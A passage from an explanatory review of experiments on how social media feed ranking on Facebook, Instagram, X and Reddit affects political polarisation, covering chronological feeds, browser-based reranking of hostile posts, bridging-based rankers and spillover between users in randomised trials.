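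In a second experiment over the same months, Guess and colleagues removed every reshared post from the Facebook feeds of another group. Resharing carries posts to people who don't follow the original author, so critics often blame it for spreading outrage. Without reshares, the proportion of the feed that came from friends fell by 10 percentage points, and posts from Groups and Pages replaced it. People saw less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources. They also spent about 5% less time on Facebook than the control group. Their time was 64% above that of the average American user, compared with 73% for the control group.

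The researchers had expected polarisation to fall as well, but it did not measurably change. People whose feeds had no reshares knew less about recent news, by 0.07 SD, evidently because resharing had spread both accurate and unreliable news.

In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of leaving the whole platform. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% got $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before election day. The control group got $25 to stay off it for one week, so the experiment measures the effect of five extra weeks away. During those five weeks, 15–20% of the six-week group still logged in on a typical day, compared with nearly 90% of the control group.

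Leaving Facebook lowered affective polarisation by 0.031 SD (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.062), and leaving Instagram lowered it by 0.030 SD (−0.003 to 0.064). Neither result was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. They could rule out effects on issue polarisation larger than 0.04 SD in either direction. Leaving reduced political activity by 0.167 SD for Facebook and 0.090 SD for Instagram, mainly because people posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions, but it did not change turnout.

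The researchers fairly describe the effect of five weeks away on polarisation as "close to zero". But the estimates for the two platforms are almost identical, and simply pooling them gives a reduction of 0.03 SD, with a confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.05. This only hints at a real effect, because the calculation ignores the correction for multiple outcomes. According to figures that Allcott and colleagues cite, American affective polarisation has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978. If the effect is real and lasts, five weeks away from either platform would undo nearly a year and a half of that growth.

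### The emergency measures and Meta's part in the research

Around the election that autumn, Meta temporarily changed Facebook's ranked feed to slow the spread of inflammatory posts and false claims about voter fraud, using what it called "break glass" measures. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in a 2024 letter to *Science*, which had published the chronological-feed study, that these measures had reduced misinformation in the control group's feed. Readers might therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does. The journal's editors wrote that the measures may have affected the study's conclusions, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

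The objection matters because a change to ranking affects only the ranked feed. Suppose Facebook's normal ranking would have drawn 5% of the feed from untrustworthy sources, and the emergency changes cut this to 3%. A chronological feed with 5% would then look worse than the ranked feed, although the two would normally be equal.

Guess and colleagues stood by their study. Random assignment still made the two groups comparable, and the experiment still measured the effect of losing the feed Facebook was running at the time. The emergency measures limit how far the findings apply to other periods. They weaken the finding on misinformation more than the one on attitudes, because many participants answered the attitude questions before or soon after election day, when the post-election measures had had little time to take effect. Even so, Cunningham points out that Facebook had already sharply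 reduced partisan content before the experiments began. If the ranked feed was less partisan than usual, the experiments would have underestimated the effect of a normal one.

*Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* also objects that none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the changes. It argues that academics who rely on a platform's own classifiers produce findings that others can't replicate. Meta's software, for instance, classified which users were conservative.

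The project did have safeguards. The academics took no money from Meta, had the final say over the analysis and text, and registered their plans before they had the data. Meta could not block publication. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor and the project's appointed observer, called the studies rigorous and ethical but said that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

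Wagner's criticism gives little reason to doubt the estimates, but it is a reason to consider which questions the experiments left out. All four took something away from people who already used Facebook or Instagram, usually for years, so they didn't test the effect of giving a ranked feed to people who had been without one.

### Switching the algorithm on at X

In 2023, X let users choose between the ranked For You tab and the chronological Following tab, so Gauthier and colleagues could run an experiment without the company's help. They used the polling firm YouGov to recruit Americans who said they used X at least several times a month. In July they randomly assigned each participant to one of the two tabs and offered $2.50 for staying on it until a second survey about seven weeks later. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the second.

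Before the experiment, 76% of participants used X's default ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments. About half of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and about half of the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed switched it off. In each experiment, the researchers compared the people who switched with those who stayed.

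Switching the algorithm on moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The index combined views on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, and the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm off moved the index a statistically insignificant 0.02 SD in the same direction.

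| Result after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed ranked | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of policy priorities that matched Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

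Affective polarisation and party identification did not change significantly in either experiment. Judith Möller, a communication scholar, finds this unsurprising because media usually have more influence on which issues people consider important than on stable attitudes such as party loyalty. In Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, she calls the experiment very careful and its effects small. Möller also noticed that people who had to change feeds dropped out more often. The gap was small (22.7% against 20.9%), and Gauthier and colleagues found that even selective drop-out would not remove the main result.

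About 600 to 800 participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but only 11.3% of the ranked one. Political activists' share was higher in the ranked feed, at 27.3% compared with 21.5%, as was that of conservative posts, at 17.1% compared with 14.6%. The share of liberal posts was nearly the same in both, at 33% in the ranked feed and 32% in the chronological one.

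These figures fit poorly with the isolation account. Ranking increased the conservative share of the political posts that Democrats saw from 5.4% to 9.3%, so their ranked feeds were less one-sided than their chronological ones. But Democrats' attitudes hardly changed. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test the difference between the groups reliably. If the pattern is real, the algorithm moved Democrats and Republicans further apart on policy without making them dislike each other more.

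That result also exposes a gap in the Meta studies, which measured polarisation. Allcott and colleagues scored each policy opinion by how closely it matched the respondent's own party. If Facebook had moved everyone slightly to the right, Republicans' scores would have risen and Democrats' would have fallen, and the average might not have changed. The study's measures of support for Trump would pick up such a shift. Leaving Facebook lowered reported net votes for Trump by the equivalent of 1.3% of his voters switching to Joe Biden, but this effect fell just short of the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

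### Do the two effects really differ?

One significant result and one non-significant result don't by themselves establish a difference. The switch-off effect could have been real but slightly too small to detect. If switching off simply reversed the effect of switching on, it should have moved the index by −0.124 SD, and the two effects should add up to about zero:

**switching on + switching off = 0.124 + 0.017 = 0.141 SD**

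The published significance levels imply a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in an estimate) of about 0.043 for the first number and 0.023 for the second. Because the two experiments used different people, the standard error of the sum is √(0.043² + 0.023²), or roughly 0.049. The sum is nearly three times its standard error, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.24, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The switch-off experiment alone rules out a leftward shift of more than about 0.03 SD, a quarter of the switch-on effect.

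The effects therefore do differ. The reason is much less certain, because the two experiments also differ in whose feeds changed.

### Followed accounts as an explanation

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm's influence lasts because it changes whom people follow. Someone who turns on For You sees a conservative activist's posts, likes them and follows the account. If they later return to the chronological feed, the activist's posts still appear. Long-time users of the ranked feed already followed such accounts before the experiment began, so switching off the ranking left much of its influence in place.

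Direct evidence supports the first half of this explanation. Among the users who shared their account names, those who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, and conservative activists in particular. At the end of the study, posts from conservative accounts were 9 percentage points more common in these users' chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched, although the confidence interval ran from 2.6 to 15.5. Switching the algorithm off did not change which accounts people followed.

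The second half, that these accounts kept people's attitudes where they were, is an inference. New followers alone can hardly account for the shift in attitudes, because switching the algorithm on raised the share of people following any conservative account by only 3.7 percentage points. If nobody else's views had changed, these people would have had to move by more than three SDs each to raise the average by 0.12. People who already followed conservative accounts may have followed more of them, and recommended posts can persuade people who don't follow the author. People persuaded this way might stay persuaded after the posts disappear, in which case the lack of reversal would reflect lasting opinions as much as lasting follows.

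If followed accounts preserve the algorithm's influence, removing the accounts as well should have a larger effect than removing only the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues therefore cite an experiment from before the 2018 midterm elections, in which people who left Facebook for about a month scored 0.16 SD lower on an index of political polarisation. But Cunningham shows that the result depends heavily on one question in the index, about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant. The 2020 experiment was far larger and found at most a slight fall in polarisation. People who leave a platform also lose everything else on it, so these experiments give the explanation only weak support.

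### People who had chosen the chronological feed

The switch-on result comes entirely from the 24% of participants who were using the chronological feed when the study began. Most of them must have chosen it, since X showed the ranked feed by default. They were slightly older than the other participants and more likely to be white (82% against 77%), to have a college degree (63% against 56%) and to use X for hard news.

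Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the participants so that the groups resembled each other in these respects, and the results barely changed. They also found that people whose background made them likely to choose the chronological feed did not respond differently from everyone else. So age, race and education don't explain the difference, but something the survey didn't measure still might. For example, people who seek out a setting that turns off recommendations may want more control than most, and may react more strongly when an algorithm starts choosing the posts they see.

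The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), an announcement from one author's university, says the followed accounts explain the asymmetry. The paper says only that they help explain it, and that unmeasured differences between the groups may also contribute.

The results table offers some support for the paper's explanation. On all three political measures, people who switched the algorithm on ended up close to those who had used it all along, while people who stayed on the chronological feed were less conservative. We would expect this pattern if exposure shifts opinions within weeks and the shift lasts. But this compares people who had chosen different feeds, so part of the match could be coincidence.

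Treating the 1,206 as new to the algorithm is also a problem, because Twitter had ranked its timeline since 2016 and many of them had probably used the ranked feed before leaving it. If the algorithm's effects were permanent, these people should already have had them when the experiment began, and switching it on again should have done little. Perhaps they left before it had much influence, or the algorithm had changed since. The effects may also fade over months or years, which a seven-week experiment could not detect.

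A better test would switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Researchers could switch it on for a random group of chronological users, switch it off again for half of them, and survey everyone several months later. If the half who switched back stayed more conservative than people who had never switched, the difference could not be explained by comparing different kinds of users. Removing the accounts that some of them had followed while the algorithm was on would show whether those accounts were responsible.

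### Results from 2023 and the current ranker

The experiment took place before Musk endorsed Trump and more than two years before X introduced its Grok-based ranker. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, warns that X constantly changes its algorithm, so the results could be different today.

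The tilt in content survived some of those changes. In November 2024, sixteen months after Gauthier's experiment began, Morosini and colleagues found that right-leaning posts were 23% more common in For You than in Following, with no significant difference for left-leaning posts. Gauthier and colleagues' figure for conservative posts was 20%. Both studies found a tilt towards the right, but they labelled posts differently and one used artificial accounts, so the closeness of the two figures means little.

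Neither study covers the ranker that X has used since January 2026. The new ranker gives replies less weight, which could reduce the advantage of activists who provoke arguments. But it learns from past reactions, including those to accounts that the old ranker introduced, so it could continue to favour the same accounts. The size and direction of the effect in 2026 are unknown.

The direction may also depend on what users find engaging. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in the same collection of expert comments that the algorithm promoted engaging posts, which happened to be more conservative in that setting. On his account, a similar algorithm could push people left in another country or on another platform. If X's owner instead influenced which posts did well, the result would be more particular to X. An experiment that only switches the whole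 algorithm on or off can't show which explanation is right.

### What a null result from switching off can show

The Meta experiments are good evidence that giving individual users a chronological feed for a few weeks would probably not reduce their dislike of the other party by more than a few hundredths of an SD. The X experiment supports the same conclusion. Offering people a chronological option is therefore unlikely to reduce polarisation much in the short term.

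Experiments that switch the algorithm off or on are much weaker evidence about how ranking has affected people up to now. Suppose the algorithm has introduced someone to 20 of the 100 accounts they follow, and those 20 write half of the posts. After a switch to the chronological feed, those accounts still write half of the posts. The experiment compares two feeds that the algorithm has already shaped, so it measures only what ranking adds to that list of accounts. It cannot show what users' politics would be if they had never used the algorithm. This limit applies even if Gauthier and colleagues are wrong about why X's effects lasted.

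But lasting effects can't explain every null result. Switching X's algorithm *on* exposed people to more activists and less professional news, yet it changed the combined index of partisanship and affective polarisation by only −0.004 SD, give or take roughly 0.035. This is a more serious problem for the provocation account than the Facebook results are, because these people gained the ranked feed rather than losing it.

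The short duration cannot fully explain this result either, because feelings towards the other party can change within days when researchers choose which posts to move. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved hostile political posts up or down in X's feed, which shifted these feelings by about two degrees on the feeling thermometer. Switching between For You and Following changes the amount of hostility along with news, entertainment, strangers' posts and much else, so it is a poor test of the effect of hostility alone.

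## Does changing what the feed rewards reduce hostility?

Two research groups have tested the effect of changing whether or where particular kinds of post appear in a feed, without help from any platform. They let the platform rank posts as usual, then changed the selection or order in the user's browser, a technique called reranking.

### Reordering a feed inside the browser

Piccardi and colleagues, whose experiment appeared in *Science* in November 2025, paid volunteers $20 to install a browser extension and use X on a computer every day. Each time a volunteer loaded the For You tab, the software went through five steps:

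1. X's server sent a batch of 35 posts, five of them advertisements, and the extension intercepted it before the page could display it.
2. The extension passed the posts' text to the researchers' server, where a small language model picked out the political posts in about half a second.
3. A larger model, GPT-3.5, checked each political post for eight attitudes that earlier research had treated as harmful to democracy. A post's score was the number of attitudes it expressed, from 0 to 8.
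4. The server moved posts that scored 4 or more.
5. The extension handed the new batch to the page, which displayed it in the normal way.

The control group's posts went through the same process but came back in their original order, so all participants had the same delay of about three seconds when they first opened the feed. Afterwards, 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

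The method doesn't work on phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, praises the method for letting researchers work independently of the platforms, but warns that people who use X in a browser and let researchers alter their feeds may not resemble other users.

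### Moving hostile posts on X

The eight attitudes include dislike of opposing partisans, support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and distrust of people in general. Posts that expressed at least four of them ("hostile posts") made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

The researchers ran two experiments at the same time in July and August 2024, with 1,256 people in total. Each lasted ten days, and the feeds stayed unchanged for the first three. In one experiment, the server moved each hostile post down by position × score × 10 places, so a post in third place with a score of 4 would drop 120 places. Since the median participant saw 94 posts a day, few people would have scrolled that far, and exposure to hostile posts fell by 91%. In the other experiment, the server inserted about 11 extra hostile posts a day, which raised exposure by 23%.

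A day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). People who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). The published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reports no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans.

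Short surveys inside the feed also asked people how they felt at that moment, on a scale from 0 to 100. Anger fell by 5.1 points and sadness by 3.7 when people saw fewer hostile posts, and anger rose by 5.1 and sadness by 4.4 when they saw more. Calm and excitement didn't change. The effects on emotions were no longer significant in the final survey, and Piccardi and colleagues think these effects were probably short-lived. But that survey asked people to rate from memory, on a five-point scale, how often they had felt each emotion over the past week, so it could easily have missed a modest change.

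Under the provocation account, people should warm to their opponents if hostile posts disappear, and in the experiment they did. But the extra hostile posts came from the feeds of other participants who supported the same party as the reader, so many were probably attacks by the reader's own side. The experiment therefore supports a slightly different version of the account, in which angry allies may turn people against the other party as much as insults from opponents do.

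The experiment also gives less support to the idea that ranking specifically promotes hostile posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. On these figures, a feed that rewards engagement would increase hostile content mainly by showing people more politics.

It isn't clear whether X would lose business with a calmer feed. The 2024 preprint found no significant change in visits, time, likes or reposts. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the published version found that people with the calmer feed spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

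### Five rankers on three platforms

Besides demoting hostile posts, a platform could promote posts that people on both sides of a divide are likely to value, an approach called bridging-based ranking. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of this idea on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. Judges chose three of the rankers in a competition, and the research team picked two more. The study's extension worked much like Piccardi's, but it could also add and delete posts.

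**Uprank Bridging** reorders posts and comments by their average score on six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. Classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit estimate how strongly each text shows these qualities. Jigsaw paid for part of the work on this ranker and the next.

**Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** starts with the same average and subtracts two penalties:

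**score = bridging average − ½ × divisive-rhetoric average − ½ × toxicity average**

The toxicity average covers rudeness, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. The other penalty covers fearmongering, stereotyping, and a combined measure of scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation.

Suppose a nurse writes about a patient who died after the local hospital closed, and furiously blames the governor. The post shows compassion and includes personal detail, so its bridging average is 0.5. It also scores 0.3 for divisive rhetoric and 0.2 for toxicity, which lowers its total to 0.5 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.25. A cheerful post about the county fair has a bridging average of 0.3 and no penalties. Uprank Bridging ranks the nurse's post above the fair post, and the version with penalties reverses that order.

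**Diverse Approval** looks at who would like a post. The language model GPT-4o-mini rates how valuable, interesting and engaging the average Democrat and the average Republican would find it, from 1 to 5:

**bridging score = the lower of the two ratings**

A post that Democrats would rate 5 and Republicans 2 gets a score of 2, and one that both would rate 3 gets a score of 3. Averaging the two ratings would have ranked the first post higher. The ranker replaced all posts about political or social issues with ones that scored at least 3, and added more if such posts made up less than 15% of the batch.

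**Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that might surprise people about either political side, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for slavery, or the news that Texas produces more solar power than California. It also used posts where only the source or only the message matched the user's politics.

**Add News** inserted posts from 95 news outlets that two rating organisations considered reliable. A quarter of the posts came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. The posts matched subjects the user already saw. The ranker removed nothing, and its additions made up at most 15% of the feed.

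### What the rankers changed

The extension was installed by 17,095 people, but many soon removed it, and the main sample is the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week. The survey just before the election drew 5,700 responses, and the one before the inauguration in January drew 3,739. Only 53% of the main sample answered either survey, so the findings on attitudes come from about 5,000 people. Response rates were similar across the rankers and the control group, which makes comparing them fairer. But the participants were not typical, since about 62% were Democrats or leaned that way.

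The table shows how each ranker's users differed from the control group after adjusting for baseline differences. An asterisk marks a result that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Affective polarisation (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
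| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

The team pooled all five rankers, as planned, and found that affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD (95% confidence interval from just above zero to 0.05). If the rankers had no effect, a result at least this far from zero would occur by chance about one time in 40. That meets the usual threshold of one in 20, but the team had named ten main outcomes in advance, and a strict correction for ten tests would lower the threshold to about one in 200.

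All five estimates are in the same direction, which is encouraging. But every ranker was compared with the same control group, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be with separate control groups. If the shared group happened to become unusually polarised, all five rankers would appear to reduce polarisation.

There was no significant change in well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party, support for political violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. Even Add News did not significantly improve scores on a quiz about recent headlines. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

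People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. They were asked whether they had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers account for most of the decline, which was concentrated among Democrats. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray suggests that experiences may have worsened because news about the other side is a bit depressing, and because the team had no chance to test the rankers on users and improve them first.

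Stray and colleagues report that the rankers increased time spent on X by 0.32 minutes a day and reduced it by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit. Participants spent only about three minutes a day on X in the browser, so that increase is roughly a tenth. These pooled figures need some caution because they are almost identical to those the supplement gives for the two Jigsaw-based rankers alone. A simple average of all five rankers gives an increase of about 0.13 minutes on X and decreases of 0.29 on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit.

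The effects go in the same direction either way, and four of the five rankers seem to have increased time on X, which is surprising if X's own ranking already maximises it. But Diverse Approval, which follows the idea of cross-party approval most directly, cut time on X by about a sixth and produced the smallest fall in polarisation. The finding that a platform can reduce polarisation without losing users therefore depends on the ranker and the platform.

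### Comparing the two results

| | Piccardi and colleagues | Stray and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,256 | 9,386, of whom about 5,000 answered a later survey |
| Platforms | X | Facebook, X and Reddit |
| Time with a changed feed | 7 days | Up to about six months, with the last survey in January |
| Change to the feed | Hostile political posts moved down, or more of them inserted | Five rankers that promoted, added or replaced posts |
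| Thermometer measure | Rating of the opposing party | Own party's rating minus the opposing party's |
| Effect in degrees (95% interval) | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) with fewer hostile posts; −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) with more | −1.5 (−3.0 to +0.1) |

Piccardi's 2.1 degrees is based on ratings of the opposing party alone, while Stray's 1.5 degrees is based on the gap between people's ratings of their own side and the other, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Stray and colleagues cite them together as evidence that this kind of research may be producing replicable results. In Stray's data, people seem to have warmed to their opponents and cooled towards their own side by about the same amount, although neither change was significant on its own. If half of the 1.5 degrees came from greater warmth towards the other party, the figure to compare with Piccardi's 2.1 is about 0.7.

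According to the data files for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), participants rated both parties before the experiment but only the opposing party afterwards, so nobody can compare their ratings of their own party before and after.

The 1.5-degree thermometer result is also less certain than the 0.027 SD index result. Its confidence interval includes zero, so it is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The index result is significant because the index also includes questions about how comfortable people would be with friends from each party.

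A smaller effect in the longer experiment would make sense, because its participants had much less exposure to altered feeds. Piccardi's participants had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, and the researchers had excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political. Stray's participants spent about eight and a half minutes a day in the browser on all three platforms combined, and their phone feeds were unchanged. Three of the rankers did not change Facebook's feed until 21 October, about a week before the pre-election survey began.

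Both groups compare their results with the long-term growth of polarisation in the United States. The gap between Americans' ratings of the two parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so Stray and colleagues describe 1.5 degrees as reversing about two and a half years of growth. The arithmetic is right, but the confidence interval runs from zero to five years of growth. The result also depends on the period chosen, since at the faster rate that Boxell and colleagues found for the years since 2000, about 0.93 degrees a year, 1.5 degrees equals about 19 months of growth.

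Piccardi's "three years" applies the same idea to ratings of the opposing party alone, and implies a rate of about 0.7 degrees a year. Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power* stresses that the experiment produced this change in a single week, which can suggest that a month of calmer feeds would undo twelve years of change. The historical change has lasted and involved a whole country, whereas Piccardi measured volunteers one day after their feeds went back to normal. The comparison helps readers picture the size of the effect, but it is not evidence that feeds caused the historical rise or that reranking could reverse it.

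Stray calls the effects of an algorithmic change permanent and "potentially compounding". They could last as long as a platform kept the ranker running, but there is no sign yet that they compound. Several months of treatment did not produce a larger effect than seven days did, though this is a poor test of compounding because the doses differed.

A better argument for taking small effects seriously is that a ranker acts continuously and a platform can apply it to all its users at once. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which other attempts to reduce partisan dislike, mostly single sessions, shifted feeling-thermometer ratings by an average of 5.4 degrees. Those effects tend to fade, and someone has to recruit each participant.

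The numerical results of the reranking studies conflict with those of Meta's experiments on Facebook and Instagram much less than news coverage has suggested. Stray and colleagues present a reduction of 0.027 SD as a success, while Allcott and colleagues described the 0.031 SD reduction from leaving Facebook, on a similar though not identical index, as "close to zero".

Piccardi's result stands out from the earlier research. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza, argues in the same Science Media Centre Spain collection that experiments which adjust the political mix of a feed often do little, while those that target animosity have a measurable effect. He is probably right about X during an election campaign. Add News does not fit this view well, because it reduced polarisation as much as any other ranker without removing any animosity.

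### Rewarding approval from both sides

Diverse Approval used a language model to predict what each party would like. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2026) used real votes instead. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted up, voted down or ignored 72 short posts, each arguing a position on one of six topics. Another 1,000 people then gave their views on those topics, read feeds of three posts each, and gave their views again.

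The researchers chose the three posts in one of five ways: at random, by total engagement, by approval from the reader's own political side, by approval from both sides, or by how much they were likely to improve the group's accuracy. Posts that the reader's own side approved of led to the most polarised and least accurate beliefs. Posts that both sides approved of increased agreement between liberals and conservatives only in some cases. Selecting for accuracy improved people's factual judgements compared with random or engagement-based selection.

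The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) concludes that "small algorithmic changes can have large effects". This may be true of opinions people give right after reading three posts on the subject, but a real feed spreads its influence over hundreds of posts, most of them unrelated to politics.

The study also measured beliefs about issues rather than dislike of opponents, so its results concern ideological polarisation. Its most polarising rule is only a rough imitation of a commercial feed. The rule selected posts that the reader's allies had approved of, whereas X's formula also rewards replies from people who hate a post, so the experiment is a better test of a filter bubble than of provocation.

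Participants rated the feeds that polarised them most as more insightful. In Stray's experiment, Add News reduced polarisation but worsened people's reported experience. Both findings suggest that it is hard to make politics calmer and users happier at the same time, although Brady's diversified feed on Bluesky seems to have done so.

### Deciding what counts as hostile

Somebody has to define a good or bad post for each of these rankers. Some of Piccardi's eight attitudes, such as support for political violence, would have few defenders. Others are ordinary political positions. One is opposition to cooperation between the parties, and a party's supporters sometimes have good reason to refuse a compromise. Another is support for undemocratic candidates, and Americans disagree bitterly about who those are.

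The model flags a post only if it expresses at least four of the eight attitudes, so a post that expresses one or two is not flagged. Even so, the model flagged 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds and 29% of those in Democrats'. Republicans' feeds may have been more hostile, or the definition may fit the way Republicans argue better than the way Democrats do. A platform that adopted the ranker would immediately face a dispute over which explanation is right, and evidence that both parties respond to the treatment in the same way would not settle it.

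Chenyan Jia, one of the experiment's leaders, told Northeastern Global News that "we didn't remove anything", because removing posts might raise concerns about censorship. People could still find the demoted posts by scrolling far enough, but for most readers demotion differed little from removal in practice, because they saw 90% fewer of these posts.

Bridging-based ranking lets the two sides decide which posts rank well, but its designers still choose which sides count. Diverse Approval uses a model to estimate how the average Democrat and the average Republican would rate a post, so a post from a small movement that both parties dislike can never score well, whatever its merits. Many causes that are now popular started out that way. The ranking also depends on how well the model represents each party, and the team did not systematically check its ratings. Classifiers can also fail in unexpected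 ways. The Jigsaw set originally included one for nuance, which the team dropped after finding that it mostly picked out long comments.

The nurse's post shows the risk of penalising anger, since people with a serious grievance are more likely to be angry than people who are happy with how things are. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. That is a reasonable aim, but their formula counts moral outrage against a post and cannot distinguish a justified accusation from a baseless one.

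The results don't show that the penalty is necessary. Polarisation fell by 0.042 SD with the penalty and by 0.015 SD without it, but the experiment was too small to distinguish the two rankers. Add News did as well as the version with penalties and left every angry post in place, though users liked it less. Until a larger experiment separates these effects, the case for demoting anger in general is weaker than the case for demoting the narrower class of posts that Piccardi targeted.

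Letting users choose their own ranker would make the definition of hostility less contentious, because a ranker would demote posts only for readers who had chosen it. Members of Stray's team are building GreenEarth, open-source software that would offer such rankers to people on Bluesky and related apps. But people who enjoy political fights are probably the least likely to choose a ranker that shows them fewer.

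## What experiments on individual users miss

The teams led by Guess, Piccardi, Stray and Gauthier all randomised individual users. This design captures the whole effect of a feed only if one person's feed doesn't affect anyone else. That is usually a safe assumption in a trial of blood-pressure pills, but on social media people read what other users write. If a calmer feed leads someone to post fewer insults, their friends see fewer insults, including friends in the control group.

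When a treatment also affects the control group, statisticians call it interference, or spillover. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from food delivery. An app tests a feature that makes customers order faster. Those customers take the available drivers, so the control group waits longer and the feature looks better than it is.

### A worked example

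Suppose that reranking lowers a user's hostility to the other party by 1 point on a ten-point scale. It also makes the people they talk to friendlier, which lowers the user's hostility by up to 0.5 more if all their contacts have the new feed. If everyone starts at 6:

**hostility = 6 − 1 × own treatment − 0.5 × share of contacts treated**

"Own treatment" is 1 for someone with the new feed and 0 for someone without it. When researchers assign the feed to individuals at random, the share of a person's contacts who have it is, on average, the same as the share of all users who have it.

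| Share of users treated | Hostility, treated | Hostility, untreated | Difference the trial measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1 |
| Half | 4.75 | 5.75 | 1 |
| 90% | 4.55 | 5.55 | 1 |
| Everyone | 4.5 | – | – |

Both groups have the same mix of contacts, so the spillover lowers hostility equally in both and cancels out of the comparison, however large the trial is. If the platform gave everyone the new feed, hostility would fall from 6 to 4.5, and the trial would have missed a third of that 1.5-point drop.

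In principle, researchers could look for the spillover in the control group, whose score drops from 6 to 5.75 when half of all users are treated, but real trials are far too small for this. About 23,000 people took part in the test of a chronological Facebook feed, or one in 10,000 of the site's American users. Even if all of them had been treated, the formula predicts a drop of 0.00005 points among everyone else, which would be undetectable during a presidential election.

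The spillover could also reduce the benefit. If a platform demoted insults for everybody, people who write insults would lose replies, and some might write nastier posts to win them back. If this made every user 0.4 points more hostile, full adoption would lower hostility by only 0.6 points. A small trial would still show a drop of 1 point, because the people in it who write insults would keep nearly all of their audience.

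A Facebook trial on individual users overstated the effect of a change to its job listings. The jobs team tested moving vacancies with few applicants higher up the list, and counted applications to jobs that had none. Once a treated user applied to such a job, later applications to it from the control group no longer counted. This lowered the control group's figure and made the change look more effective. The trial on individuals showed a 71.8% increase, compared with 49.7% when the team treated everyone in some local areas and no one in others.

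### Randomising groups of connected users

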